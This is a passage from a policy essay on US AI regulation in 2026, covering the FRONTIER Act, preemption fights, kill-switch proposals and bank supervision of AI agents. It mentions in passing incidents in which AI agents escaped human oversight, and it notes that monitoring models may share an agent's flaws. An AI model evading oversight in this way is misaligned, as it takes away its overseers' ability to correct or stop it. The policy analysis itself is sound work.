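An audit of this kind detects broken promises, but it can also discourage developers from making ambitious ones. Suppose one developer promises ten safety tests and completes nine, while another promises two and completes both. The first developer fails the audit and the second passes, even though the first did far more testing. Requiring a minimum number or quality of tests would remove that problem, but the regulator would then have to know which tests matter.

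The state laws on advanced models are also limited to catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 covers more ordinary harms and applies to deployers. It concerns automated systems that influence important decisions about people. According to the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026), two groups that represent banks, developers must tell deployers about a system's training data, known limits and proper use. Deployers must notify the people affected, keep records, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct their data and ask for a human review.

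The human review comes after the decision. It helps someone who was wrongly refused a loan, because the bank can still lend the money, but it would do little for a customer whose money has already gone to a fraudster.

President Trump has tried to discourage such laws by threatening, in an executive order of December 11, 2025, to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas, among others, to withdraw or narrow legislation, but did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

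### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or started to. Larger companies have more duties:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
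|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

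The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, which partly addresses the concern that AI rules go out of date. But the department could raise, not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If better methods allowed a smaller company to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the department could not extend the law to that company.

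The licensed verifiers would come closest to enforcing a level of protection. A verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That test may be too easy to pass. Suppose an AI model offers $100 billion in benefits and carries $60 billion of expected catastrophic harm, and a $1 billion safeguard would cut that harm to $10 billion. The AI model passes without the safeguard because its benefits exceed the expected harm. In the spending model, a firm that paid for all the harm would buy the safeguard, because each dollar spent on it would prevent $50 of expected harm.

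As introduced, the bill also sets no fine for a developer that rejects its verifier's advice, though later regulations might. It does allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a very large developer that fails to hire a verifier, withholds records or does not respond to a report. The developer would have to publish a summary of the report, so much of the pressure to improve would come from bad publicity.

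Even the maximum fine would matter much more to some developers than to others. A year of daily fines comes to $365 million, which is about a fifth of yearly revenue for a company that barely counts as very large, but less than 1% for one with revenue of $50 billion a year.

The bill has a stronger remedy for emergencies. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and after that for renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Those penalties are more likely to influence managers, because managers at German banks seemed to respond to action taken against them personally.

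Each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, and the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A verifier that approved a dangerous model might therefore pay for none of the harm. It could lose its licence, which would deter it if it expected to stay in business and the department was willing to act.

The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The accident at Firm B is far too small to qualify. If one flaw caused losses at 100 payment companies, the total could exceed $1 billion, but a court might have to decide whether the losses counted as a single incident.

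The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

A shorter bill introduced at the same time, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, would require one specific safeguard. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). An inspector could test that ability more easily than a general promise to manage risk, for instance by ordering a shutdown and timing it. But a switch limits damage only if somebody notices the problem, so it would not replace monitoring.

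### May the states go further?

Much of the argument in Congress is about what should happen to state laws. A federal law can set a minimum and let states require more, or it can *preempt* state laws, which means replacing them and preventing new ones. In the second case, the federal minimum is also a ceiling on what states can require. The proposals differ:

| Proposal | What it would require of developers | What it would do to state laws | Stage |
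|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Safety frameworks | Override laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports, frameworks, audits and licensed verifiers | Override laws on developers' disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | In committee, September 2026 |
| Senate draft | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Override state AI laws | No published text, mid-September 2026 |
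| SAFE AI Act | Frameworks, incident reports and outside checks | Let states require more | Outline, November 19, 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported an objection from Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation. He said the draft turned the existing floor of state laws into "a federal ceiling". A document that Trahan's office released with the draft described the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", and said that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

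The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The FRONTIER Act narrows the subjects on which it overrides the states, but it drops the three-year limit, so the states would get their powers back only if Congress changed the law.

Supporters of preemption want developers to follow one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). If 20 states each required a separate $2 million audit, a developer would spend $40 million on audits that produced largely the same information. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) also make a constitutional argument in *The Commerce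 Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In their view, Congress should govern the national AI market, while states should police harmful uses within their borders. They argue that proposals like those in California and New York risk imposing costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh the local benefits.

A national rule can raise safety in some states and lower it in others. Suppose the 2% firm from the spending model operates in a state that requires it to spend $3 million on safeguards, which leaves $5 million of expected harm. If Congress replaced that rule with a national minimum of $1 million, expected harm would rise to $37 million. A similar firm in a state with no rule would have to raise its spending from $0.7 million to $1 million, and its expected harm would fall from $50 million to $37 million. On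 these numbers, the national rule would reduce total harm only if there were at least 2.4 firms in states with no rule for every firm in a strict state.

If the federal rule were only a minimum, the firm in the strict state would still spend $3 million and the other firm would still improve. Total harm could only fall, though the firms would still have to pay to follow different rules. The best choice therefore depends partly on how weak the federal rule is. If Congress required $3 million everywhere, preemption would not reduce safety until the technology changed and $3 million was no longer enough.

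Unlike the firms in this example, developers usually release the same model throughout the country. A strict rule in California may therefore protect people in Texas too, so replacing it with a weaker federal rule would remove more protection than the example suggests. Supporters of preemption object to this effect because it gives California's legislature influence over people who cannot vote for it.

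The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate deployers, as long as they imposed no duties on how developers build, test or release models. A state could require Firm B to add an approval step and a log. Most of the dispute over preemption therefore doesn't affect Firm B, and neither outcome would by itself set a minimum standard for the firm. A state that regulated only deployers would also risk developers doing less of the safety work.

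### Who should set the standard and check it?

Senate negotiators were considering a more demanding rule in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that their draft would create a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court.

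A duty of care comes closer to requiring a level of protection than a duty to publish a framework does, because a developer could breach the duty of care while fully following its own framework. But courts would have to decide how much care is enough for a new kind of model. If they compared each developer with its rivals, as they often do in negligence cases, the duty would do little to make the leading developers safer.

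The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models.

On September 16, two days after Stan's article appeared, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, and five individuals wrote to the Senate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, with compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They argued that the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped human oversight, had shown that voluntary transparency was not enough.

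The letter makes a strong case for outside checks, and the example of the German banks that understated their own risks supports it. But the letter doesn't propose a standard, such as how many hours of expert testing a model should undergo or how often a safeguard may fail. The campaigners want to give a public body the power to set such standards and revise them.

They also want that body to do the first checks itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that there is no private market for independent checks on AI developers yet, and that one will take time to develop. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers from the start, so a very large developer would not have to hire one until a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed. Government staff could do the checks in the meantime, if the government could hire enough people who understood the models.

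Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept narrow preemption covering only the federal government's own checks on advanced models. It adds that obeying the federal rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. This fits Shavell's argument for using regulation and liability together.

The House outline of November 19 adopts several of these demands. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy propose compulsory frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text, so the outline shows which approach has support in both parties but not how strict the minimum would be.

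### Banks already have a supervisor

Financial firms are unusual among deployers because officials already inspect how they manage risk. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board published a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. The practices cover areas such as human oversight, transparency and cyber risk, and national regulators would decide how to apply them. One is that institutions "can develop" a framework for rating the risk of each use of AI, or adapt one they already have. This is advice about process, and a bank that ignored it would not automatically face a penalty.

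The two banking groups welcomed the consultation but warned regulators against turning the results into a checklist. They want rules that depend on the risk of each use and let banks build on their existing controls. They write that banks that give agents more freedom already specify where an agent may act alone, where a person must sign off and how to shut the agent down. Firm A's approval rule would fit easily into such a system.

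The groups also report that AI systems overseeing AI agents have sometimes been more accurate than human reviewers. If so, a law requiring a human check could make some payments less safe, and it would be better to require a minimum success rate against test invoices. But the groups give no figures, and the same invoice might fool both the agent and a supervising model that shares its weaknesses.

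US bank regulators' April guidance on models does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The regulators planned to ask for public comment on how banks use both. Until they finish that work, a bank's agent falls under general expectations about sound management.

The Global City prefers existing rules for a broader reason. It argues that AI mostly magnifies risks that financial regulation already covers, and that detailed rules may be out of date by the time they are written. Britain has followed this approach, creating no new AI rules for finance and relying on measures such as the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes senior managers answerable for decisions made with AI. This could work better than requiring a firm to appoint a chief AI risk officer, because it gives people who already have power a personal reason to manage the risks. Singapore is moving towards more explicit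 expectations. It began with voluntary principles in 2018, and in November 2025 its regulator proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions.

Existing rules protect people only where a regulator has authority over both the firm and the use. A travel agency or software company that lets an agent spend its customers' money may have no such regulator. The banking groups argue that strict rules for banks alone would shift activity to less regulated firms, and they ask for comparable standards wherever the risks are comparable. They are arguing against burdening banks, but their reasoning also supports extending minimum safeguards to companies like Firm B.
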